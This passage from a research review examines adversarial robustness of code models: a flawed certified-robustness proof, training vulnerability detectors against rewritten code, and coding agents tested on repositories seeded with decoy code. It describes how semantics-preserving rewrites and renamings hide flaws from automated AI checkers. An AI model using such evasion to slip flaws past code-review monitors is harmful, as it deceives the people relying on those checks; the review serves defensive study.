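Proper masking alone would not repair the proof. The number of votes the attacker can take away depends on the joint probability that the model answers correctly on a copy of the original program and that the copy retains a name the attacker will change. Han and colleagues bound this joint probability by the product of the two separate probabilities, $p\beta$. That step is valid if the two events are independent, but the joint probability can be larger if the model does best on copies that retain the names the attacker changes. Without further assumptions, it can be as high as $\beta$ (or $p$, if that is smaller), so a safe rule subtracts all of $\beta$.

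Suppose a program has six identifiers, each copy retains one of them, and the vote share is known to be exactly 0.8. With $r$ renamings, $\beta$ is $r/6$.

| Names the attacker changes | $\beta$ | ENBECOME's rule, $0.8-0.8\beta$ | Full subtraction, $0.8-\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.300 |

ENBECOME's rule certifies two renamings, and full subtraction certifies one. (If 80 of 100 sampled answers were correct, the lower bound on the vote share would be only about 65%, and both rules would certify fewer.)

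The second certificate can be false. Suppose each masked copy keeps one of six variable names and replaces the others with random names. The model is always right when the copy keeps the first or second name, and right 70% of the time when it keeps one of the other four, so the correct answer's vote share is $(1+1+4\times0.7)/6=0.8$. If an attacker gives the first two variables names that always mislead the model when visible, the share falls to $(4\times0.7)/6$, or about 0.47, and the majority changes in a task with two possible answers.

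Levine and Feizi's proof subtracts the full overlap probability, so it does not have this problem. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, their classifier took 45 pixels at a time as input. It was about 97% accurate, and they certified more than half of the test images against any change to eight pixels.

Zeng and colleagues use the product in their work on masked text, although they start from a correct formula. That formula multiplies the overlap probability by the probability that the model is right, given that the copy shows at least one changed word. The second probability depends on which words the attacker changes, but they estimated it by averaging over randomly chosen words. The estimate was almost identical to the overall vote share, so they used the vote share instead. The two had to agree, because every copy is equally likely to overlap with a random set of words. The product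 rule is therefore exact on average for an attacker who picks words at random, but too optimistic for one who picks the words that matter most. Han and colleagues cite this work when they describe earlier smoothing methods for text, and their proof uses much of the same notation, so they may have taken the step from it.

For text, the difference is moderate. If each copy of a 38-word news article shows four words, certifying the article against five changed words requires a vote share of about 90% under the product rule and 95% under full subtraction. Zeng and colleagues reported certifying at least half of their news articles against five changed words when they masked 90% of each text. Accuracy was 91.1% at that setting, compared with 96.2% when they masked 40%.

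For ENBECOME, the product makes no difference when all 100 answers agree, because the upper bound on the vote share is then almost 1. The product inflates the radius only for some programs where the vote is less decisive. Using edited names is the more serious error because it leaves every reported radius unproven.

Both errors can be fixed. A corrected version would replace the selected names with placeholders, subtract the full overlap probability, and probably train the model on masked programs. If each copy showed one name, the certificate would be limited to fewer than half of the identifiers, because $r/h$ must stay below 0.5. Showing no names would remove this limit, but that is anonymization, which doesn't require voting.

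### Attack success and running time

ENBECOME's usefulness as a practical defence does not depend on the proof. Han and colleagues compared it with SPACE and RoPGen on CodeBERT. SPACE trains on perturbed embeddings, while RoPGen, originally a defence for models that identify a program's author, trains on programs rewritten in different coding styles. The table gives accuracy on unmodified programs and the success rate of each attack, as percentages.

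| Task and defence | Accuracy | MHM | ALERT | CODA | Average of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, none | 61.86 | 36.12 | 46.80 | 44.39 | 42.43 |
| Defect detection, RoPGen | 63.40 | 20.50 | 21.47 | 23.34 | 21.77 |
| Defect detection, SPACE | 64.23 | 23.40 | 29.85 | 28.64 | 27.29 |
| Defect detection, ENBECOME | 62.15 | 8.80 | 8.74 | 11.70 | 9.74 |
| Clone detection, none | 96.72 | 8.71 | 17.73 | 38.10 | 21.51 |
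| Clone detection, RoPGen | 97.30 | 2.19 | 3.92 | 10.51 | 5.54 |
| Clone detection, SPACE | 97.05 | 5.76 | 10.64 | 21.03 | 12.47 |
| Clone detection, ENBECOME | 96.72 | 0.95 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 1.33 |

Two published figures need correcting. The abstract reports a 0.29% drop in ENBECOME's accuracy on defect detection, but the results show a rise of 0.29 points. RoPGen's average for clone detection is listed as 3.52%, but its three rates average 5.54%. ENBECOME still has the lowest success rate in every column.

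If these rates count only programs that the model originally classified correctly, average robust accuracy on defect detection rises from about 36% without a defence to 47% with SPACE, 50% with RoPGen and 56% with ENBECOME. That is a large gain, but 56% is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Small disturbances seem enough to break most adversarial names. In a test with ALERT on 1,000 programs, editing 30% of the characters lowered the attack's success rate from 47.0% to 10.2%, and raising the edit rate to 100% lowered it only slightly further, to 9.1%. Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 did not help. Accuracy fell by 1 to 1.4 points in these tests, so the small accuracy gain in the main results is not reliable.

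Voting may also make the model look more robust than it is, because MHM and ALERT both use changes in the model's confidence to guide their search. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of combining the answers on the same kind of masked news articles. Under a word-substitution attack called TextFooler, the classifier's accuracy was 42.7% when it averaged the model's scores and 55.1% when it counted votes. They concluded that majority voting can sometimes mislead greedy searches that rely on scores. Han and colleagues did not test ENBECOME with averaged scores, so the size of this effect on code is unknown.

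The defence also lowered ALERT's success rate on other models in defect detection:

| Model | Accuracy, before / after | ALERT's success rate, before / after | Reported radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31% / 63.10% | 79.11% / 25.46% | 1.43 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20% / 63.61% | 77.88% / 13.32% | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14% / 49.01% | 86.54% / 30.04% | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16% / 45.75% | 68.74% / 28.65% | 1.02 |

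StarCoder and CodeLlama are much larger language models, but they performed at about chance level here, so their robustness has little practical value. On CodeChef, a defect dataset with four possible outcomes, ENBECOME lowered the attack success rate from 81.53% to 17.12%, but also lowered accuracy by 4.26 points.

ENBECOME saves training time but predicts more slowly. For defect detection, a prediction took 0.724 seconds with ENBECOME, 0.015 with SPACE and 0.010 with RoPGen. For clone detection, ENBECOME took 1.535 seconds and the other two took about 0.015 each.

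These times leave out generating the copies. Han and colleagues count that as preparation and report 1,328 seconds for defect detection, compared with 2,240 seconds of training for SPACE and 141,010 for RoPGen. But training happens once, while ENBECOME has to generate new copies for each program it checks. The test set had 1,000 programs, so with generation included, ENBECOME takes about 2.05 seconds per program. Its total time passes SPACE's training time after about 1,100 programs and RoPGen's after about 69,000. ENBECOME suits a developer who can't retrain the model or who checks few programs.

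### Rewrites outside the certified set

Even a corrected certificate would cover only renaming. If the attacker adds an unused declaration, the new line remains in every renamed copy, so no copy of the attacked program matches a copy of the original. CODA changes program structure as well as names, so its lower success rate against ENBECOME is experimental evidence rather than part of the guarantee.

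Text classifiers have the same problem, since a single inserted word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, address this by deleting random words instead of masking them. Their certificate covers insertions, deletions and replacements, up to a total number of edits. If each copy loses 90% of its words on average and the vote is unanimous, the certificate covers at most

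$$\big\lfloor\log_{0.9}0.5\big\rfloor=6$$

edits. On spam detection, the median certificate reached this maximum of six, and accuracy was 97.81%, compared with 98.02% for an undefended model.

A limit on edits suits added lines of source code better than renaming, even if the limit counts whole names and symbols instead of characters. Adding the line `int upperhexdigits;` to the Java sorting function takes three edits, which is within a limit of six, but renaming `array` throughout takes nine. A certificate for code would have to count a consistent renaming as one change and still allow for added lines.

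The limit on the number of renamings is a weakness too. Renaming every variable preserves a program's behaviour just as well as renaming one, whereas changing more pixels in an image makes an attack easier to see. Someone submitting a program to an automatic checker can usually rename as many variables as they like. A radius of 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers therefore helps mainly where something else discourages large changes, such as a reviewer who compares the new version with an old one.

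The average radius is also a poor measure of how many programs the model handles correctly. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied this for smoothing with continuous noise. In one of their examples, the inputs are split evenly between two classes. With 50 queries per input, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average radius of 0.565, while one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input has 0.544. The second classifier scores higher with 100 queries, but the first scores higher again with 200.

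The same problem can arise with identifiers. In a set of programs where half are defective and every program has six identifiers, a model that always answers "defective" produces a unanimous vote every time, so it gets a certificate for two renamings on each defective program. The average number of certified renamings is 2 if only correct answers count and 1 if wrong answers count as zero. Levine and Feizi's measure, certified accuracy, is more informative because it gives the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate at each radius.

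### Whether a certificate provides security

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Its main point is that a certificate measures the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction, even if the original prediction is wrong. If an attacker submits a program with misleading names and the model wrongly classifies it as safe by a large majority, that wrong answer is also certified. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments because they know the correct answers. ENBECOME's algorithm, for example, compares the majority answer with the true label before it calculates a radius, but a deployed checker has no true label.

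A valid certificate can still show that an attack didn't change the model's answer, if the user knows the attacker's limit. Suppose a submitted program has a certificate for two renamings, and the user knows that the attacker changed at most two names. The original program must then lie within the certified set, so the model would have given it the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees a constant prediction against an attacker with a known limit, but stress that it doesn't show whether the prediction is correct or whether someone has tampered with the input.

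They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows a program's radius can skip the renamings within it, which are certain to fail, and search beyond it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and that researchers are developing these methods for technical users who understand the limits. They agree that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but object to presenting it as a general guarantee, because users may then neglect other safeguards. This objection applies to ENBECOME's abstract, which says that adversarial examples within the radius can never cause a wrong classification. Even with a correct proof, that promise would hold only for renamings of programs that the voting classifier already classifies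 correctly, and only with the stated statistical confidence.

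## Vulnerability detectors trained on rewritten code

An attacker who wants to get a flaw into a project has a reason to mislead the automatic vulnerability detector that checks the project's code. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) describes checks that decide without human review whether code may go into a product.

The attacker also works under three constraints, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) list in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*. The rewritten program must work as before, still contain the flaw, and not look obfuscated, because users distrust obfuscated code from strangers.

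Average accuracy is a poor measure of vulnerability detectors. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable. A detector that never flags anything would be 99% accurate. One detector that Li and colleagues tested missed 9.9% of vulnerable code (its false-negative rate) and wrongly flagged 7.0% of safe code (its false-positive rate). In this project, it would miss 10 vulnerable functions and raise 693 false alarms, for an accuracy of 93.0%. On rewritten code, its false-negative rate averaged 74.8%. If attackers rewrote all 100 vulnerable functions, it would miss 75 of them, but its accuracy would only fall to 92.3%.

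ENBECOME evaluates defect detection by accuracy and attack success rate. Both measures count false alarms and missed flaws equally, even though a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time while a missed flaw reaches users.

### How ZigZag trains a detector

Li and colleagues applied their ZigZag training method to four detectors. One of them, SySeVR, is a recurrent network that reads program slices, which are small groups of related statements. The other three read whole functions. A convolutional network and a recurrent network take tokens as input, and another recurrent network takes paths through the syntax tree.

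The data consist of 6,803 C programs from two public collections, the National Vulnerability Database and the Software Assurance Reference Dataset, with 6,865 vulnerable and 10,843 safe functions. Li and colleagues rewrote every program with Tigress, a tool for transforming C code. They used eight of its transformations, one of which splits a function in two. In the published example, the output also has a `while` loop where the original had a `for` loop, pointers instead of arrays, and plain numbers instead of named constants. Experts spent about 105 hours checking 200 vulnerable programs and confirmed that the rewritten versions had the same flaws.

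The simplest defence is to add rewritten programs to the training set. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves many examples close to the decision boundary, where a small change flips the answer. ZigZag instead divides the detector into a feature generator $F$, which turns code into a list of numbers, and two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which each turn those numbers into a probability that the code is vulnerable. Training has four steps:

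1. Train $F$ and both classifiers on the original programs, starting the classifiers from different weights.
2. Keep $F$ fixed and find the hard examples, which are the rewritten programs that at least one classifier gets wrong. Train the classifiers to disagree on these as much as possible while still classifying the original programs correctly.
3. Keep the classifiers fixed and train $F$ so that they agree on the rewritten programs.
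4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For SySeVR, Li and colleagues used eight rounds.

If $X$ is the set of original examples, $X'$ the rewritten ones and $X''$ the hard ones among them, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\min_{C_1,C_2}\Big[L(X)-\mathbb{E}_{x\in X''}\big|c_1(x)-c_2(x)\big|\Big],\qquad \min_{F}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in X'}\big|c_1(x)-c_2(x)\big|$$

Here $L(X)$ is the two classifiers' combined loss on the original examples, and $c_1(x)$ and $c_2(x)$ are their probabilities.

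Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.4, and one classifier gives a rewritten vulnerable function a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.3. The second classifier misses it, so it is a hard example. Step 2 might push the probabilities apart to 0.9 and 0.1. Step 3 then has to change the function's features until the classifiers agree again, as they already do on features that resemble those of the original programs. An attacker would now have to fool two classifiers whose decision boundaries are far apart.

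The objective in step 3 doesn't include the correct labels, so the classifiers could come to agree on a wrong answer. Only the loss on the original programs in step 2 works against this.

Li and colleagues describe ZigZag as adversarial training. Its objective is min-max, but it maximizes over classifiers rather than rewrites. Under the strict definition of adversarial training, ZigZag is an elaborate form of data augmentation, because Tigress produces the rewritten programs before training and training includes no inner attack to find the rewrite that would most harm the current model.

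### What ZigZag gains

In the main experiment, training used three of the eight transformations. The test set contained unmodified programs and versions rewritten with all eight, so five transformations were new to the detectors. Each cell gives the percentage for the original detector, then for the version trained with ZigZag.

| Detector | F1, unmodified code | Vulnerabilities missed, unmodified code | F1, full test set | Vulnerabilities missed, full test set |
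|---|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR | 88.1 / 92.0 | 9.9 / 10.9 | 35.7 / 81.7 | 68.1 / 19.2 |
| Convolutional, tokens | 82.1 / 83.1 | 18.8 / 17.9 | 47.0 / 69.5 | 49.9 / 29.5 |
| Recurrent, tokens | 88.2 / 85.5 | 12.0 / 16.5 | 50.6 / 75.8 | 46.3 / 22.7 |
| Recurrent, syntax paths | 88.0 / 86.6 | 12.4 / 14.5 | 51.3 / 77.3 | 45.9 / 21.1 |

The gains on the full test set are large, but three of the four detectors miss more vulnerabilities in unmodified code than before.

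A further experiment, on SySeVR alone, varied the transformations used in training. Li and colleagues report an 11.5% lower false-positive rate, a 47.4% lower false-negative rate and a 44.1% higher F1 than with no transformations. These differences are in percentage points. With the three transformations of the main experiment, for instance, the false-positive rate fell from 19.9% to 8.4%, a relative fall of 58%.

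The averages cover five training sets with three, three, four, six and eight transformations. The last set includes every transformation, so the averages do not measure performance on unseen transformations alone. In the main experiment, which separates seen from unseen transformations, F1 for each of the four detectors was only 1 to 3 points lower on the five unseen ones than on the three seen ones.

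Most of SySeVR's improvement in F1 and false-negative rate came from ordinary training on the rewritten programs, which raised F1 on the full test set by 34.1 points and lowered the false-negative rate by 35.6. ZigZag's alternating steps added another 11.9 and 12.9 points. ZigZag contributed more to the false-positive rate, which fell 3.9 points with ordinary training on rewritten code and a further 6.9 with ZigZag. Training took 2.5 hours without rewritten programs, 4.7 hours with them and 11.5 hours with ZigZag.

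An attacker needs only one rewritten version to escape detection, and these averages don't show how much being able to choose that version helps. Li and colleagues also tested the detectors on flaws reported between 2017 and 2019 in FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL, three widely used open-source programs. They list 49 cases across the four detectors in which rewriting hid a known flaw. After training with ZigZag, the detectors caught the flaw in at least one rewritten version in every case, but in 38 of the 49 they still missed it in at least one other.

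### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, asked whether training on rewritten code also helps with rewrites that were not included in the training. They tested six pre-trained models on two datasets, measuring accuracy on CodeXGLUE/Devign and F1 on VulDeePecker. CodeXGLUE/Devign has 26,400 functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, 45.6% of them labelled vulnerable. VulDeePecker comes from the same two public collections as the ZigZag data.

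Their eleven transformations are mostly small edits:

- renaming the function or its parameters at random;
- reordering the parameters, or moving the function's body into a separate function;
- inserting unexecuted code, a comment, white space, or a call to an extra function;
- removing all comments, or adding code from the training set as a comment;
- applying one of the other ten, chosen at random for each function.

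Reordering a function's parameters would break any caller that still uses the old order, so it preserves the label rather than the program's behaviour.

For each transformation, Risse and Böhme trained a model on functions rewritten with it. They then tested the model on functions rewritten with that transformation and, separately, with each of the others. The table gives accuracy on the original CodeXGLUE test functions, then the change in points when those functions are rewritten.

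| Model | No rewriting | Trained on original code | Trained on the same transformation | Trained on a different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| PLBart | 63.3% | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Average | 65.7% | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 |

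On VulDeePecker, detectors lost an average of 4.3 F1 points when trained on original code, 0.8 when trained on code rewritten with the same transformation as the test code, and 5.9 when trained on code rewritten with a different one. Risse and Böhme report F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the average losses without training on rewritten code are 0.025 and 0.043.

They report that training on the same transformation restored 69.0% of the loss on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, while training on a different one increased the loss by 30.2% and 77.5%. Each figure is the average of six models' percentages, so a model that lost almost nothing counts as much as one that lost a lot. When calculated from the average losses instead, the restored share is 72% and 81%, and the increase is 28% and 37%. The 28% increase on CodeXGLUE is only 0.7 points. The safest conclusion is that training on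 a different transformation does not help, whether or not it does harm.

The transformations differed widely in how much they lowered accuracy. Renaming, changing white space and removing comments lowered it by about 1 point or less. Adding a call to an extra function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model. Renaming may have had little effect only because the new names were random and not chosen by a search.

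This experiment tests data augmentation rather than worst-case training, because the rewrites each model saw weren't chosen to raise its loss. The results show that a model can learn to ignore one irrelevant edit without learning to ignore irrelevant edits in general. They don't show that training with an inner attack that uses many kinds of rewrite would fail in the same way.

### Why the two studies disagree

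ZigZag's detectors did almost as well on unseen transformations as on seen ones, while Risse and Böhme found no benefit. ZigZag's two classifiers are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since Li and colleagues got most of SySeVR's gain from ordinary training on rewritten programs.

The transformations are a better explanation. Li and colleagues used eight, all from one tool, Tigress. In the published example, Tigress split the function and also changed loops, arrays and constants. If its other transformations leave some of the same traces, training a detector on three of the eight also exposes it to much of what the other five do. By contrast, inserting a comment and reordering parameters leave no such traces in common.

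The training sets also differed in variety. ZigZag's contained the original programs and at least three rewritten versions. Risse and Böhme applied a single transformation to every training function, which left no unmodified functions for comparison. When they trained on a random mixture of the other transformations instead, accuracy on the held-out transformation partly recovered. They point out that some of their transformations, such as the different kinds of comment, resemble each other, so the mixture probably contained some similar to the held-out one.

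How the data was split may matter more than where it came from. VulDeePecker draws on the same collections as the ZigZag data, and the models' average F1 on it was about 87, close to the 88 that SySeVR scored. Li and colleagues divided their programs at random, which can put near-copies of a program in both the training and test sets. A detector can then score well by recognising the program instead of the flaw. Risse and Böhme used published splits, and in VulDeePecker they removed duplicates and replaced words that gave away the label, such as "bad" in a comment above a vulnerable function.

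The two studies measure losses of different sizes. Rewriting lowered SySeVR's F1 by 52 points on a test set that mixes unmodified, seen and unseen code. Risse and Böhme's transformations lowered performance on VulDeePecker by 4.3 points, so augmentation had much less to recover. Both results fit the view that augmentation protects against rewrites that resemble the ones in training. Training on Tigress's output and testing on Risse and Böhme's edits would be a stricter test of ZigZag than holding out transformations from the same tool.

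### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A detector that flags every function is perfectly robust to rewriting, since no rewrite can change its answer. Risse and Böhme's second test identifies such a detector by using edits that should change the answer. They paired 13,100 vulnerable functions from CodeXGLUE with their patched versions, for a total of 26,200 functions.

| Training data | Accuracy on the standard test | Accuracy on vulnerable and patched functions |
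|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Vulnerable and patched functions | 55.9% | 59.8% |

These figures are averages over the six models. After standard training, the best model, VulBERTa, scored 52.7% on the patched pairs, and CodeBERT scored 29.4%. Half of the set is vulnerable, so an accuracy below 50% means that a model flagged patched functions more often than vulnerable ones.

Wrong labels can't explain this. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found a flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on 9. Even if the 32 functions without a confirmed flaw were all safe, a perfect detector would score 84%, because it would be right on both versions of 68 pairs and on one version of the other 32.

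Function length may be part of the explanation. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter removal of duplicates. In its training set, 0.27% of the shortest functions and 9.38% of the longest are vulnerable, and 81.1% of fixes make the function longer. A detector that has learned to associate length with vulnerability will therefore often rate the fixed version as more likely to be vulnerable. In one example, Bian and colleagues added wordless comments to a vulnerable function until it was as long as the fixed version. CodeBERT's vulnerability estimate rose above the alarm threshold, although the code itself had not changed.

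### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Bian and colleagues train their own detector, CFVul, on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. During training, both versions are given the same length as a separate input, and the loss is lower when the vulnerable version gets the higher estimate. To make a prediction, CFVul averages its estimates over several fixed lengths to reduce the influence of the function's real length. It also processes the whole function in overlapping windows, because CodeBERT alone processes only the first 510 tokens, which may not include the fix.

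CFVul ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 59.4% of PrimeVul's test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the fix lengthened the function by more than 15%, CFVul ranked 48.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 25.8% for CodeBERT. CFVul removes much of the bias, but it still detects few of the flaws.

*VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) also trains on pairs with opposite labels, but a language model writes the second version by making a minimal change to the first. Pairs alone may be too narrow a training set. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a detector built on a reasoning language model, at first used only patched functions as safe examples. The model learned shortcuts and some of the patches were unsound, so its training data was expanded to include ordinary safe programs. Risse and Böhme similarly found that training on patched pairs lowered accuracy on the standard test by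 almost 10 points.

Fine-tuned language models have the same difficulty. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with and without examples of step-by-step reasoning. Models trained without reasoning scored well when the safe examples were unrelated functions, but they raised many false alarms on patched code and did worse on code rewritten without changing its meaning. Training with reasoning reduced both problems but lowered recall, so the models missed more flaws, which is a serious drawback in a security check.

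Some detectors are robust for reasons other than training on rewritten code. *LLMxCPG* (2025) filters out many irrelevant edits by extracting the statements relevant to a possible flaw before passing them to a language model. On PrimeVul, rewriting the code lowered its precision but raised its recall, so a larger share of its errors were false alarms.

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested several models on 48,182 functions rewritten with changes such as negated conditions and converted loops. Most models performed worse, but UniXcoder stayed consistent, which the paper attributes to its contrastive pre-training. In Risse and Böhme's experiments on CodeXGLUE, however, UniXcoder lost more accuracy than any of the other five models. How robust a model appears relative to others can therefore depend on the rewrites used.

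Larger models are not always more robust. *SoK* (2025) compared UniXcoder with six large language models under attack. GPT-4o's results changed least, by about 4.4% on average, followed by UniXcoder's at 6.1%. Those of Gemini and Llama 4 changed by about 19%. UniXcoder also outperformed the large language models on unmodified code.

Adversarial training has had more success in detecting malicious software packages, a related task. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) used it to make a decision-tree detector up to 2.5 times as robust without changing its performance on unmodified packages. The test used the same set of transformations as the training, so it doesn't show whether the detector would also be more robust to other transformations, which is the question Risse and Böhme raised.

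The most recent evidence on detectors built on language models is discouraging. Sun and colleagues found that, for five of the six models they tested, edits that leave the flaw in place can hide at least 87% of the vulnerabilities the model had caught.

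## Large language models for code, with and without robust training

Tests in which an attacker hides vulnerabilities from a language model are hard because the attacker keeps trying edits until one works. Most other tests of large models for code use random rewrites, which measure the average drop in performance rather than the worst case. The average drop is usually small, though it is large for a few models. Most efforts to reduce it also use random changes, and full min-max training of models this large is rare.

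### Predicting what a program returns

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tests 14 models on execution prediction. The model reads a short Python function and one call to it, and must predict the value the call returns. For example, if the function appends "a" to a string, the right answer for `f("x9j")` is `"x9ja"`. The functions come from CRUXEval, a public benchmark. A meaning-preserving rewrite cannot change the right answer, and anyone can check it by running the program.

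One set of rewritten programs had structural changes: swapped operands, swapped blocks, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, and added dead code. Another set replaced every identifier with a name drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects. The new names were unrelated to the function but familiar to the models, because common names were more likely to be drawn. Spiess and colleagues ran each rewritten program to confirm that its output had not changed. They did not search for rewrites that would mislead a particular model.

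The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models.

| Model | Original programs | Renaming | Structural rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 75.75% | 76.40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 98.37% | 95.79% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 93.88% | 87.92% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 66.13% | 57.87% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 66.13% | 61.25% | 61.66% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.88% | 47.00% | 45.65% |
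| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.88% | 34.63% | 34.55% |

Renaming lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 points across the 14 models, but by only 2.8 points when GPT-5.2 is excluded. Structural rewrites lowered it by an average of 4.9 points, or 3.5 without GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2's 23-point drop may have little to do with renaming. Its accuracy also fell to 79.61% when only the programs' inputs changed. It fell to 76.17% on the original programs and inputs when Spiess and colleagues expanded the prompt with instructions to track types and exceptions. The new prompt made GPT-5.2 wrongly predict an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, and the cause of the other new errors is unclear. On programs that ran without an error, GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% in every condition except the benchmark's exact combination of program, input and prompt.

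A model that had learned the benchmark's published answers during training would show this pattern. In that case, about 76% would be GPT-5.2's ordinary score on the task at the study's default settings, and renaming would lower its score very little. Testing it on functions written after its training would help show whether it had learned the answers. The other models don't show this pattern, so their smaller losses are better evidence of how much rewriting matters. All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier.

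Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed across programs. When Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs, GPT-5 Nano got 96.6% of them right, but it got every input right for only 82.8% of the programs. The renaming test tried one set of new names per program. Trying many sets and counting only the programs handled correctly under all of them would give a lower figure, and a guided search would probably lower it further.

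### Coding agents in rewritten repositories

A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a software project, editing its files and running its tests. The program that connects the model to these tools is called a scaffold. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents still fix reported problems after the surrounding code has been rewritten. It used 54 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real projects. An agent resolves a problem if the project passes a fixed set of tests after the agent's edits.

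The study used 14 kinds of rewrite, including renaming local variables, swapping branches, unrolling loops and adding redundant `try` blocks. Each rewritten version of a project combined three of them, applied to 70% of the suitable places in the selected files. These files were chosen at random, but always included the ones that the known solution changes. In the median case, the rewrites changed 7% to 8% of the lines.

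Two of the rewrites add an unused string or method that contains a word from the problem description, so an agent that searches for the word also finds dead code. To check that the rewrites preserve behaviour, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one throughout three projects. All of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same results as before.

Agents can act differently each time they attempt the same task, so one failure on rewritten code is weak evidence that the rewriting caused it. Each agent therefore attempted each problem 20 times in the original project and once in each of 20 rewritten versions. The experiment covered all 16 combinations of four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5), two scaffolds and two benchmarks.

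Rewriting lowered the average success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the loss was statistically significant in six. The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro with a simple scaffold called mini-SWE agent. Three of the 26 problems account for about two-thirds of that loss.

The models' robustness ranking depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 with the more feature-rich OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 and 0.5 respectively. On average, the four models lost less with mini-SWE agent than with OpenCode on both benchmarks (1.3 points against 1.9 on Verified, and 1.9 against 3.7 on Pro). A robustness figure for a model alone may therefore not predict how an agent built on it will behave.

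Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that brittleness is specific to particular pairings of a problem with an agent, but their evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 14 of 432 pairings, and about 22 would do so by chance if the error rate were exactly 5%. The actual error rate may be lower when nearly every run succeeds, but 14 is still too few to identify which pairings are brittle.

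Rewriting raised costs more consistently than it lowered success rates. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more in all eight combinations, partly because the agents processed more text at each step. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode but hardly changed with mini-SWE agent.

Individual runs show how the rewrites caused problems. Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the problem description and got lost among the decoys. Kimi saw a test fail, attributed the failure to a string that a rewrite had split in two, and submitted a wrong solution. MiniMax found that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before making its changes. Restoring an earlier version would not be an option if an attacker had written the code from the start.

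Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on the harm such rewrites can do, because they chose the rewrites without looking at the agents' responses. They also ran each agent only once per version, which measures the average efficiently but cannot show whether an agent always fails on a particular version.

### Fine-tuning on reworded prompts

A model that writes code from an English description can also fail when the description changes. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the code, the prompt or the comments, and by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences. A model may handle typing errors in a request well but misleading variable names badly, so its results on one are weak evidence of how it will do on the other.

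The same group later tried to make models robust to changes in the prompt. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, started from CodeGen-2B, StarCoderBase-1B, StarCoderBase-3B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and CodeLlama-7B at two numerical precisions. They count the two versions of CodeLlama-7B separately, which gives six base models rather than five.

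The training set contained 30,087 programming requests with answers. Liu and colleagues altered the English text in nine ways:

- at the level of characters, by adding typing errors, swapping letters or changing capitals;
- at the level of words, by inserting synonyms, replacing words with synonyms or changing word endings;
- at the level of sentences, by translating the text into another language and back, or by putting it into the past or the future tense.

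Each of the nine methods produced one altered training set. Three more sets each combined the methods at one level, and another combined all nine. Fine-tuning on these 13 sets and the unaltered set produced 14 variants of each base model. Further experiments varied the amount of training data and the share of altered prompts, bringing the total to 33 variants per base model. The alterations were random and stayed fixed during training, so this is data augmentation.

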